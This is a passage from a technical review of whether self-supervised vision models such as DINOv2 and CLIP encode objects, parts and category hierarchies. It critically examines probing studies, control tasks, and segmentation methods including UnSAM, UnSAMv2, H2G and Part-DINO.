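| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Supervised, Large | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP, Large | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE, Large | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The probe on DINOv2-Large avoided about 64% of the errors made by a baseline that always gives the same answer, while the probe on MAE avoided only about 14%. A single threshold on the distance between two embeddings reached 77.16% accuracy, more than the quadratic probe did on MAE. The models have very similar architectures, so these differences suggest that the grouping comes from training.

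Some of the comparisons are less reliable. To give every model the same patch grid, Li and colleagues enlarged the images for CLIP and cut them into several crops of 224 by 224 pixels. CLIP may therefore have processed two patches of a large object in separate crops, which could lower its score. In CLIP and the supervised model, accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer, so we can conclude little from which layer scored highest. In DINOv2-Large, however, accuracy rose through the middle layers and peaked at layer 18, about three-quarters of the way through the model.

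The quadratic probe also beat plain cosine similarity and the model's own query-key product. (The printed formulas for these baselines carry a minus sign, which would make similar patches less likely to count as one object. Unless that is a misprint, the baselines were too weak to be informative.)

### Three red cars and a boat

High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether a probe separates individual objects or mostly separates kinds of thing. To test this, Li and colleagues built an image containing two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. They applied the trained DINOv2-Large probes to it layer by layer. In early layers, a patch matched others with a similar surface, such as those on a red car or the boat's hull. In the middle layers, the matches narrowed to the individual object, and in the late layers they widened to all the cars.

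In a simpler version with two identical cars and a boat, pairs with one patch on each car correctly score near 0 before layer 12. Their scores then gradually rise, and by the last layer many are close to 1. Overall accuracy on photographs peaks at layer 18, after the probe has started to merge the two cars. This is possible if different objects in ADE20K mostly belong to different classes, because confusing two objects of the same class then causes few errors.

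Li and colleagues attribute the late merging to a loss of positional information. Only position vectors distinguish two patches with identical pixels when they enter the network, and linear probes located patches much less accurately at layer 21 than at earlier layers. A related test on four identical cars is harder to interpret. For every patch on three of the cars, they subtracted the embedding of the matching patch on the fourth. The differences formed three clusters, one for each car, which they interpreted as codes for individual objects. But each car sits at a fixed offset from the fourth, so embeddings that encode only location could produce the same clusters.

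The evidence for the sequence from surface to object to class comes from one constructed image and a simplified variant of it. The sequence also depends on the probe. Natural photographs seldom contain identical objects, so training did little to make the late-layer probes use whatever information still distinguished the two cars. *Objects as Addresses* (2026), which examines attention directly, found late-layer attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) that distinguish between pixel-identical zebras.

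### Distance, size and class

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by a single author, retrained the quadratic probe for DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For two patches of the same object at a distance of $d$ patches, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same" followed

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c .$$

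The first term fades with distance, leaving the constant $c$. On COCO photographs, the DINOv3 probe averaged 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with $\lambda\approx5.5$ and $c\approx0.43$. The part above $c$ therefore halves about every four patches.

The probe's accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Large objects also contain more distant pairs, so Singal separated size from distance by comparing pairs within narrow bands of object size. Distance mattered far more than size. In DINOv3 on ADE20K, pairs less than 3 patches apart averaged 0.74 in every band, and pairs 10 to 15 patches apart averaged between 0.54 and 0.59.

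The decay also appeared with two other probes, a diagonal one and a small two-layer neural network. Between near and far pairs, the average in DINOv3 dropped by 0.19 with the quadratic probe, 0.33 with the diagonal one and 0.44 with the network. CLIP showed a similar decay. Singal concludes that the decay is a property of the representation, not the probe. But all three probes learned from the same kind of pairs. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs in training but not their distances, and nearby patches lie on the same object more often. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that location is easy to decode from DINOv2 embeddings, so any of these probes could have learned to favour close pairs.

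*Objects as Addresses* measures how well nearness alone predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. It reports AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. On COCO pairs from objects of the same class, nearness alone reached 0.79. When the study matched same-object and different-object pairs for the distance and direction between their patches, nearness fell to chance. On the matched pairs, cosine similarity between ordinary embeddings reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. A trained probe might do better, but easy cues probably account for a good part of any score on unmatched pairs.

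In a tree built from these scores, the decay could split a large object such as a bus into compact pieces that look like parts but aren't.

Singal's probe was also worse at separating objects of the same class, correctly answering "different" 12 to 13 percentage points less often than for objects of different classes. Same-class objects might stand closer together, so Singal sorted the pairs into bins of similar distance and averaged the gaps within the bins. The gap was 12.6 points with distance matched this way and 13.1 with size matched. On COCO, with size matched, it was 10.5.

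The same matching procedure removed an apparent advantage of 8 to 10 points for partly hidden objects, which is some reassurance that it can expose a false result. However, Singal attributes the advantage to these objects being larger, which is hard to reconcile with the lower accuracy on large objects.

A threshold on cosine similarity had a same-class gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, about half that of the trained probe. Singal treats the difference as a property of the representation and suggests that the floor $c$ reflects object class. The difference could also come from training the probe. If most different-object pairs differ in class, a trained probe will learn to use class as a shortcut. The evidence about the floor is also weak, because the curve covers only same-object pairs. A floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without the average for equally distant patches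 on different objects.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

These doubts come from a general problem with probes, which researchers have studied most in language models. A photograph's pixels contain enough information to outline its objects, so a large enough network could learn to do this from raw pixels. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned if the probe has high capacity, meaning that it can fit a wide range of patterns.

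Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

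Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe and a small neural network predicted a word's part of speech almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. The probe most similar to the same-object probe was a bilinear one, which scores two embeddings as $x^{\top}Ay$. They trained it to find the word that another word depends on grammatically. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, so a matrix of weights between two embeddings can evidently memorise a great deal.

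Patches have no vocabulary, so the obvious basis for a control task is location, which also recurs from one image to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, used such a control, giving all internal states at the same position in the chain the same random label. For images, one could divide the patch grid at random into imaginary objects, use the same division for every photograph, and train a quadratic probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same imaginary object. Its accuracy would indicate how well a probe can do from location alone.

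Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal reports a control of this kind or results from probes on an untrained network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) considers an untrained network a useful baseline because even random features contain a good deal of decodable information.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on a control task counts against the probe only if the representation lacks the relevant information, which random labels don't guarantee. This objection is strong for patches because their embeddings encode location, so a high score on imaginary objects wouldn't separate what the probe memorised from what the model encodes.

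Altering the images avoids some of these difficulties. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together, so that the probes couldn't use colour, texture or shape to tell the blobs apart. On new pictures of this kind, the DINOv2 probe was 98.7% accurate. They then broke up the outlines by rotating each blob's patches or shuffling them within the blob. Accuracy was still 87.2% on the easier of these two sets, compared with 50.1% for always giving the more common answer. About three-quarters of the gain over that baseline therefore remained without a continuous outline. The outline clearly helps, but most of the gain comes from other cues, probably including nearness.

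Low accuracy is hard to interpret as well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, show why in a proof that also applies to pairs of patches. Let $Y$ be the correct answer for a pair, $Z$ the two embeddings and $\mathcal{L}$ the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=H(Y\mid Z)+D\ \ge\ H(Y\mid Z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(Y;Z)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathcal{L}.$$

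Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the embeddings are known, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the information the embeddings carry about the answer. $D$ is never negative and measures how far the probe's estimates are from the best possible ones. The loss therefore gives only a lower bound on the information in the embeddings, and a better probe might find more.

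A probe's result also depends on which embeddings it reads. Huang and colleagues recovered less than half of the information about which features belong together from the class token, but almost all of it from the full set of patch embeddings. *Excess Separability* (2026), which adapts control tasks to detect leaked test questions in language models, therefore treats a negative probe result as weak evidence that the information is absent.

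Even when a probe succeeds under good controls, the model may not use the information it detects. Belinkov points out that a probe is trained without regard to the model's own task, so it may find a property that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore also scrambled the decoded signal inside DINOv2, which made segmentation worse.

### Separate probes for parts, objects and classes

Singal also applied the object probe to parts. ADE20K's annotations link parts to the objects they belong to, so one patch of a pair could lie on a mug's handle and the other anywhere on the mug. The probe grouped these pairs as often as pairs within the whole object. Singal concludes that the representation groups a part with its whole rather than treating it as a separate object.

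The training labels make this result almost inevitable. An object label covers both the mug and its handle, so the probe was trained to output "same" for handle-body pairs. Suppose each embedding consists of two codes, $x=(o,p)$, with a different $o$ for each object and a different $p$ for each part. A probe trained on object labels can compare the $o$ codes and ignore $p$, which gives a handle-body pair the same score as two body patches. Deleting $p$ from every embedding would then remove all the model's information about parts without changing the probe's scores. Singal's test therefore can't show that a part level is missing.

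A better test would train three probes on the same embeddings, with different labels for the same pairs:

| Pair of patches | Part probe | Object probe | Class probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on one handle | same | same | same |
| Handle and body of one mug | different | same | same |
| Handles of two mugs | different | different | same |
| Handle and table | different | different | different |

Only parts and objects are levels of the part-whole hierarchy. Classes belong to the category hierarchy, and the class probe is included here to check whether an object probe only detects that two patches show the same kind of thing.

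The labels are nested, so a probe can score well at one level by using information from the next. A part probe that detects only objects will correctly label most pairs in a photograph "different", because most pairs lie on different objects. It should therefore be tested only on pairs within one object, such as two handle patches versus a handle patch and a body patch. The object probe should be tested only on pairs within one class, and the class probe only on pairs from different objects. In each test, the "same" and "different" pairs should have matching distances and directions between patches, as in *Objects as Addresses*.

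A part probe needs a further control, because patches on one part are usually close together. One could cut each object into arbitrary compact pieces, about as large as its real parts, and train another probe on those. If that probe learned the arbitrary pieces as easily as the first learned handles and bodies, the part probe's success would be weak evidence that the vision model had learned parts.

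No published study appears to have trained all three probes side by side. *Objects as Addresses* comes closest. It separately tests foreground against background, one individual against another of the same class, and one class against another, but it uses labelled images to select attention heads rather than to train a probe. In the heads that best separated individuals, comparing patches by queries and keys worked best for telling individuals apart, while comparing them by values worked best for telling classes apart, so one head can support two different groupings of the same patches.

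The study also tested pairs of patches from different body parts, such as a head and a torso. The two parts belonged either to one person or to two people, and both groups of pairs used the same kinds of part. For each patch, the study computed the average location of the patches it attends to. These locations distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the similarity of ordinary embeddings. A person's head and torso share a signal in the model despite looking different, which is good evidence for an object level. Evidence for a part level would require distinguishing pairs of head patches from head-torso pairs on the same person.

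*Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) tested for part information by training classifiers on frozen encoders to recognise kinds of part. Most of the self-supervised encoders beat a supervised one, although MAE did not. In searches for patches similar to a given one, the self-supervised encoders tended to return the same kind of part, whereas the supervised encoder's results related more to the object. These findings are about categories of part, and an encoder could match ears across many photographs without encoding which patches make up one particular ear.

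Labels for a proper test are becoming easier to find. *COCOTree* (2026) supplies nested trees of parts for photographs, using parts proposed by a vision-language model. That model is prompted to keep dividing wherever another meaningful level is visible, so the depth of the trees partly reflects the prompt. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) trains small transformers on synthetic objects composed of known parts, so the correct groups are certain. However, results from small models on artificial data may not carry over to photographs.

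A single probe could cover every level if it were trained on a whole tree of labels. *H-Probes* (2026) does this for language models by finding a subspace in which distances between representations reflect distances in a tree. In the mug picture, the handle would be two steps from the body (up to the mug and down again) and three from the table. Handle patches also tend to be closer in the image to the body than to most of the table, so this probe would need the same controls for image distance.

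## Read-outs that recover parts as well as objects

A probe needs labelled pairs of patches, but clustering can find part-like groups without labels. In 2015, Jianyu Wang, Alan Yuille and colleagues ran many photographs through convolutional networks trained to classify objects and grouped similar patterns of internal activity. The groups, which they called visual concepts, often matched parts of objects, although some covered several different parts that look alike.

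In 2021, Amir and colleagues similarly clustered patch embeddings from a frozen DINO model across images. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in pictures of birds, DINO's embeddings of eye patches cluster together, as do those of wing patches.

Each of these clusters represents a kind of part, so the wings of two birds in one photograph fall into the same cluster. A single clustering also gives only one level of grouping. To recover both the parts and the objects in an image, a method has to build the levels itself, so the result can reflect the method's design choices.

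### How UnSAM builds a tree of masks

UnSAM makes its own training masks by a procedure that Wang, Yang and Darrell (2024), in *Segment Anything without Supervision*, call divide and conquer.

UnSAM's divide stage looks for whole objects using two existing methods, MaskCut and CutLER. MaskCut applies normalized cut to DINO's key vectors, as TokenCut does, then masks out the patches of the object it has found and cuts again to find the next one. CutLER trains a detector on the resulting masks. UnSAM runs this detector on each new image and keeps the masks with a confidence score above 0.3.

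The conquer stage divides each of these masks into parts. It crops the image to the box around the mask, enlarges the crop to 256 by 256 pixels and runs DINO again on the crop. Each patch is 8 pixels wide, so a mug that covered a few dozen patches in the full photograph now appears on a grid of 1,024. The algorithm finds the two most similar adjacent patches that lie in different clusters, merges their clusters and gives the merged cluster the size-weighted average of their key vectors. It repeats this until no similarity reaches 0.6, then saves the clusters as masks. It continues merging down to thresholds of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, saving the clusters at each one. Because clusters merge but never split, the six sets of masks are nested whatever DINO's embeddings contain.

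A cleaning step removes near-duplicates, sharpens the outlines and discards any mask that the sharpening changed a lot. This leaves an average of 334 masks per image.

The last step trains Mask2Former, an ordinary segmentation network, on these masks. In a second round, the network also learns from its own confident predictions. Its loss compares individual masks and has no term for which mask lies inside which, so the trained network returns masks without links between parts and wholes, even though the training data contains the tree.

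Wang, Yang and Darrell scored the network by average recall, the share of annotated masks that an output mask matches, averaged over a range of IoU thresholds. The annotations in COCO mark objects, while those in PartImageNet and PACO include parts. SOHES is an earlier unsupervised method that only merges from the bottom up, and SAM learned from human-annotated masks.

| Model | COCO | PartImageNet | PACO |
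|---|---|---|---|
| CutLER | 28.1% | 28.7% | 8.9% |
| SOHES | 30.5% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| UnSAM (100,000 images) | 40.5% | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAM | 49.6% | 28.3% | 18.1% |

UnSAM found far more of the annotated parts than SAM did, but fewer of the objects. It also outlined details that human annotators had skipped, such as the digits on a camera's small screen. Recall is a lenient measure, though, because it doesn't penalize masks that match no annotation. The PartImageNet results also call for caution, because CutLER is designed to find whole objects, yet it matched as many of the parts as SAM did. This may be because some annotated parts take up most of their object. PACO seems to be a stricter test of part masks, and UnSAM found about three times as many parts as CutLER did on it.

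On 1,000 images from SA-1B, the large collection of masks used to train SAM, the masks that the divide and conquer stages extracted from the frozen DINO model had an average recall of 23.9%. The trained network reached 41.9% on images from the same collection. Training on masks from many photographs evidently smooths out errors in individual masks, but it also means that a large share of the final score comes from a network that learned to produce parts.

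The 23.9% recall depends on the tool that sharpened the outlines. With a simpler tool, a conditional random field that adjusts outlines to the colours in the image, recall was only 15.3%. The higher figure came from using CascadePSP, a network trained on human-drawn masks, so the method did rely on human annotation, though only to refine the outlines.

UnSAM runs DINO twice, so its tree doesn't show that DINO ever represents objects and their parts together. The similarities that separate the mug from the table come from the full photograph, while those that separate the handle from the body come from a picture in which the mug fills the frame. An embedding of the whole scene might clearly distinguish the mug from the table but hardly distinguish the handle from the body.

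UnSAM sometimes divides an object into meaningless pieces, as it did with a dancer's sleeve cuff in one picture. Wang, Yang and Darrell attribute such errors to the clustering, which can treat folds and shadows as boundaries between entities. But the clustering's only input is DINO's key vectors, so those vectors must differ across a fold, and the algorithm turns that difference into a border between parts. Because the algorithm merges only adjacent patches, it also sometimes fails to join the visible pieces of an object whose middle is hidden.

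### Granularity as an input

UnSAM's successor, *UnSAMv2* (Yu, Darrell and Wang, 2025), replaces the fixed set of thresholds with a number $g$ between 0.1 and 1 that the user chooses. It adapts SAM-2, a later version of SAM, to take this number along with a click on a point. A low value should return a small part around the point, and a high value should return the whole object.

The training data again starts with CutLER's masks. The procedure treats the large ones as whole objects and, according to the rule as printed, attaches another mask as a part only if its IoU with the object exceeds 0.8. A mask inside the object would have to cover more than 80% of it, so a handle would never qualify. Unless the rule contains a misprint, nearly all the real parts must come from the next step, which merges DINOv3 patches inside each object at thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.5. Removing this step did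 lower the average score on two part datasets from 54.3% to 42.7%.

Each mask then receives a granularity value based on its area $A_i$ and on the smallest and largest areas in the same object's hierarchy:

$$g_i = 0.9\,\frac{\sqrt{A_i}-\sqrt{A_{\min}}}{\sqrt{A_{\max}}-\sqrt{A_{\min}}}+0.1 .$$

The formula measures relative size, not level in the hierarchy. If the hierarchy for the mug with 6 handle patches and 34 body patches contains only handle, body and mug, the handle gets 0.1, the body about 0.89 and the mug 1.0. The handle and body belong to the same partition, but their values are far apart. The body's value is close to the whole mug's, so no single setting of the dial corresponds to "parts".

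Relative size still works better than absolute size. When Yu, Darrell and Wang trained the model on absolute areas instead, the average on the part datasets fell to 44.3%. With relative size, a person far from the camera and a boat close to it both get 1.0 as whole objects, so the model can apply what it learns from one object to others.

The method converts $g$ into a set of sine and cosine values, which a small network turns into a vector that is input alongside the vector for the click. One new output unit replaces the three that SAM-2 uses to produce three masks per click. Training used 6,000 unlabelled images, with about 112 masks each, and adjusted a small part of SAM-2's decoder while leaving its image encoder unchanged.

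The following table gives the mean IoU after one click. For each result, Yu and colleagues tried ten values of $g$ and reported the best.

| Dataset | Annotated regions | SAM-2 | UnSAMv2, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrabCut | objects | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Berkeley | objects | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| SBD | objects | 64.6% | 74.8% |
| PascalPart | parts | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| PartImageNet | parts | 39.5% | 57.1% |

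The gains are largest on parts. However, picking the best of ten requires knowing the correct mask, and UnSAMv2 gets ten attempts to SAM-2's three. With only three values of $g$, UnSAMv2's average over the five datasets dropped from 73.1% to 66.7%, still above SAM-2's 58.0%.

A second check varied how accurately the user sets the dial, $g$. On PartImageNet, SAM-2 needed an average of 5.09 clicks to reach an IoU of 80%, and UnSAMv2 needed 4.21 with the best $g$. When $g$ was off by 0.1, UnSAMv2 needed 4.92 clicks, losing about four-fifths of its advantage. On PascalPart it lost about two-thirds. The model can produce good part masks, but the user has to specify the size of the part fairly exactly.

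A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can partly supply that information. Given an image and a phrase such as "head of the fish", it predicted values of $g$ that had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the best ones. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale follows the meaning of parts and wholes, not absolute area. But the correlation was still 0.75 when the model was given only the phrase. Anyone who knows that a fish's head is smaller than the fish could predict $g$ reasonably well, so relative size also explains the result.

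*UnSAMv2* presents the dial as revealing a hierarchy that was latent in SAM's features. The model scored 55.5% on PartImageNet after training on only 1,000 images, which supports this view because so little training seems unlikely to have created knowledge of parts from nothing. Still, 1,000 images supply roughly 112,000 masks, and SAM-2 had already learned from human-annotated masks. When Yu and colleagues trained the dial on SA-1B's masks alone, they obtained 54.3% on PartImageNet and 42.5% on PascalPart, most of the improvement over SAM-2 in both cases. Any latent hierarchy in the encoder may therefore have come from human annotations.

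Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their training masks carry a grouping bias from the self-supervised features and from MaskCut. Strongly textured surfaces tend to break into fragments, and rough object borders can create small spurious masks. The researchers reduced both problems by tuning the merging and confidence thresholds. This makes sense for building a useful tool, but it means that the parts the model learns depend partly on a person's judgment about which fragments look wrong.

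### Hyperbolic space and the depth of a tree

Other methods store the hierarchy in the geometry of a learned space. H2G, which groups the contents of three-dimensional scenes, uses hyperbolic space because it has room for branching. A binary tree has 1,024 leaves at depth ten, and each further level doubles the number. On a flat plane, the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius. In the hyperbolic plane (with curvature $-1$) it grows almost exponentially:

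$$C_{\text{flat}}(r)=2\pi r, \qquad C_{\text{hyp}}(r)=2\pi\sinh r .$$

A flat circle needs a radius of about 163 to give each of the 1,024 leaves one unit of circumference, while a hyperbolic circle needs a radius of about 5.8.

Shortest paths in hyperbolic space also behave much like those in a tree. The path between two leaves of a tree goes up to their lowest common ancestor and back down, and the shortest path between two points far from the centre of hyperbolic space similarly bends towards the centre. H2G uses the point on this path closest to the centre to represent the common ancestor. Training pushes that point further from the centre for two regions with the same parent than for two that share only a grandparent.

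H2G learns from binary trees that order SAM's masks by DINO's similarities. In such a tree, the algorithm may separate a mug's handle from its body and then, at almost the same height, separate the rim from the rest of the body. Treating the second split as a deeper level makes little sense, so H2G flattens neighbouring splits whose heights are close, making the handle, rim and lower body siblings. At the threshold Ko and colleagues chose, 0.18, every tree had a depth of at most two.

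That limit comes from the threshold, and a lower threshold could have left more levels, so the limit doesn't show how many levels DINO distinguishes. The limit also leaves the hyperbolic space very little to represent. Two regions can only be siblings or cousins, so there is only one kind of ordering to get right.

Ko and colleagues compared hyperbolic features with features on an ordinary unit sphere, trained on the same trees. They scored each by its overlap with annotated groups, using the best of 1,000 thresholds for each view and level. With 256 dimensions, the hyperbolic version averaged 0.835 and the spherical one 0.761. The two were nearly equal on two of the four scenes, and one scene, a bowl of ramen, accounted for most of the difference. With 16 dimensions, the hyperbolic version scored higher on all four. This fits the theory, since fewer dimensions leave less room, but four scenes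 are a small sample and such shallow trees hardly test the exponential growth of hyperbolic space.

The features also reproduced the order of merging for 93.3% of the triplets tested, compared with 91.6% on the sphere. Ko and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with their own trees, so features that accurately copied a wrong tree would also score well.

Individual pixels lie at similar distances from the centre of the hyperbolic space whatever group they belong to, but the midpoints of coarse groups lie nearer the centre than those of fine groups. This is because coarse groups spread over a wider angle, and averaging points in widely different directions gives a midpoint closer to the centre. Plots of the features therefore look like a learned hierarchy, but any nested set of regions spread out in this way would produce the same pattern. In general, a hyperbolic read-out can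 show that a tree fits well into a space trained to hold it, but not that the frozen model's embeddings were already arranged as a tree.

### What image edges add to DINO features

DINO divides an image into square patches, which can straddle the border between parts. Rawlekar and colleagues examined 26,459 patches on annotated objects and found that about 22% contained pixels from more than one part. They compared each patch's embedding with the average embedding of every part, calculated from patches well inside that part. The best-matching part's lead over the second tended to be smaller near a border. The correlation between this lead and distance from the border was 0.36, which is moderate but consistent with embeddings mixing information from neighboring parts.

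Their method, Part-DINO, takes the borders from the photograph instead. It detects sharp changes in brightness, divides the object into small regions along them, and averages the DINOv2 embeddings within each region. It then clusters the regions from a set of reference images into a chosen number of parts. In a new image, each region receives the label of the most similar cluster.

The researchers scored the methods with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of pixels belongs together, corrected so that random grouping scores about zero. On bird photographs divided into 16 parts, clustering patches scored 35.1 out of 100 and Part-DINO scored 46.0. When they drew the regions from changes in DINO's features instead of changes in brightness, the score was 39.0, so most of the improvement over clustering patches came from brightness changes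 in the pixels.

DINO's embeddings are good at recognising when two regions show the same kind of part, but much worse at locating the border between two parts. A crisp outline round a handle in the output of such a method is therefore evidence more about the photograph than about the model.

A failed clustering, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. On photographs of faces, clustering patches scored close to zero for every number of parts, while Part-DINO, which also uses frozen DINO features, scored 32.2 with four parts.

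The advantage was less clear on varied objects. On one portion of PartImageNet with 50 parts, Part-DINO had a higher adjusted Rand index than patch clustering (65.4 against 60.0) but lower normalized mutual information (30.1 against 40.4), which measures how much information the clusters give about the annotated parts. Rawlekar and colleagues attribute the lower score to the way mutual information rewards dividing an image into many small, pure clusters. They may be right, but a gap of ten points also suggests that Part-DINO's larger regions sometimes combine different parts.

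Because it relies on brightness, Part-DINO can miss a border between two parts of the same colour or mark a false one at the edge of a shadow, much like UnSAM on the dancer's sleeve. It also requires the number of parts as an input, along with an outline of the object from SAM 3, a supervised model. Within that outline, it looks for only one of the levels in the mug picture.

### Finding the names of parts in patch embeddings

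Vision-language models allow a different kind of read-out because their language component can translate a patch into words. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) used this to look for parts in LLaVA-family models, which pass CLIP's patch embeddings through a small connecting network to a language model. The study covered 2,840 annotated parts of animals and people in 567 images.

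For each patch of a cat's ear, say, the researchers took the language model's internal state at that patch and converted it into a ranking of all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary. They then looked up the rank of "ear". The score was

$$s = 1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})},$$

and each part received the score of its best patch. The three main models averaged 0.8 or more. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 puts the right word in about eighth place, which is impressive given that captions mention ears much less often than cats. The name of the whole object scored about as high in the same regions, so both "cat" and "ear" can be read from patches on the ear.

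To find out where this information comes from, Takishita and colleagues blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model barely lowered the scores, which suggests that CLIP's embeddings already contain most of what identifies a part. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model lowered them sharply, although a person's leg remained almost as recognisable as before. Most parts are evidently hard to name without information about the object they belong to.

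Surprisingly, when attention was blocked only in CLIP, the scores mostly recovered as the language model combined information from different patches. So when a complete vision-language model names parts correctly, one can't assume that its vision encoder represented them, because the language model may have inferred them.

These results are good evidence that CLIP's patch embeddings carry information about kinds of part, but not that CLIP has learned a part level of grouping, because the region came from the annotations and one good patch was enough for a high score.

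### Levels in the model and levels in the read-out

Each of these segmentation and grouping methods receives part of its hierarchy from somewhere other than the self-supervised model:

| Method | Source of whole objects | Source of finer groups | What limits the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSAM | Detector trained on cuts of DINO's affinities | DINO features from a separate crop | Six preset thresholds |
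| UnSAMv2 | The same detector for training, SAM-2 for output | DINOv3 features for training, SAM-2 for output | A scale of relative size |
| H2G | SAM masks | SAM masks in an order set by DINO | Flattening threshold |
| Part-DINO | SAM 3 masks | Image edges, labelled by DINOv2 | One level with a preset number of parts |

UnSAM comes closest to reading parts out of self-supervised features, but its preset thresholds determine the levels. There is evidence that self-supervised models can distinguish many parts, but it doesn't yet establish that they have a part *level*, a partition that stands out between single patches and whole objects.

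If such a level exists in the embeddings, it should persist over a range of thresholds. In the six-patch mug example, average linkage returns handle, body and table at any cut between 0.15 and 0.375. A partition that stays the same over a wide range is some evidence of a level, whereas one that changes with every small step only reflects where merging stopped. UnSAM saves its masks at 0.6, 0.5 and so on without checking whether the partitions are stable around those thresholds. The range should also be similar across photographs, and it should appear in the embeddings of the full image as well as in those of a crop.

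The untrained network used as a baseline for probes would be useful here too. One could run UnSAM's second stage with the same object masks, thresholds and refinement tool, but replace DINO's embeddings with an untrained network's embeddings or with average colours. Only the parts that then disappeared could be credited to what DINO learned.

A trained read-out needs a harder test, because it may have learned the levels from its labels. One could train a dial like UnSAMv2's only on whole objects and very small fragments, withholding every mask of intermediate size, and then turn it slowly from one end to the other. The frozen encoder should be self-supervised, like DINOv2, to keep human part labels out of the test. If the read-out had learned only about size, the mask around a click on a mug's handle would grow steadily and spill onto the body. If the encoder represented the handle as a unit,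 the mask should fill the handle, stay there over a range of settings, and then jump to the whole mug.

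## Levels of category across images

An image patch on a terrier's ear shows an ear, a terrier and a dog. "Terrier" and "dog" are levels of a category hierarchy, while the ear is a part of this particular dog. A model could place terriers closer to each other than to poodles, and all dogs far from cars, without representing which ear belongs to which animal.

### Class hierarchies in supervised networks

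Early evidence for category levels came from classification errors. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues studied networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. For every pair of classes, they counted how often a network mistook one for the other, then sorted the classes by similarity. More than 98% of the errors fell within one of two groups, natural objects and artefacts. If the groups were equally large, random errors would fall within a group only about half the time. Smaller groups appeared within each one, much as in WordNet, although the training labels gave no information about how the classes were related.

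The researchers also examined how strongly individual units responded to each class, and trained linear classifiers on single layers. In these networks, early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output did, while narrow groups required later layers. AlexNet, for example, distinguished dogs from other things but often confused the breeds. This order from broad to narrow doesn't show how large an image region each layer represents. An early layer might separate dogs from cars using small patches of fur, without representing a whole dog.

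Some units also respond to categories on different branches of the category tree. For example, some that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that the two groups share.

The labels used in training also affect the hierarchy. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks with the same architecture. Training on fine labels such as "Dalmatian" produced a dendrogram with no clear structure, while training on broader labels such as "dog" produced separate branches for dogs, other natural things and artificial things. No label marked the split between natural and artificial, so the network found a level above those it was taught. The separate branch for dogs can be explained by the training data, since over 10% of ImageNet's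 pictures show dogs. The researchers judged the trees by eye, and a network can confuse similar breeds without grouping all dogs in one clear branch, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) tested whether networks trained only on broad classes still separate the subclasses within them. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered the embeddings within each class and compared the clusters with subclasses the networks had never been taught. The clusters matched the subclasses poorly when the classes were natural ones, but much better when subclasses had been assigned to classes at random. A network can recognise terriers and poodles by the features they share, but if one class contains terriers, teapots and lorries, it probably has to learn separate features for each. Clear clusters inside a class can therefore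 mean that its members have little in common, unlike those of a natural category.

Repeated training runs recovered the known subclasses about equally well but mostly grouped the individual images into different clusters. A single run is therefore weak evidence for a particular set of subcategories.

### Concepts linked across layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) connects groups found in different layers. The method starts with 50 images of a class and divides each image into regions by clustering a late layer's features. It then divides those regions using the next selected layer down, and so on. The regions nest because the algorithm looks for smaller regions only inside larger ones. The method also clusters similar regions from the same layer across images into a "concept", such as wheels or tree branches.

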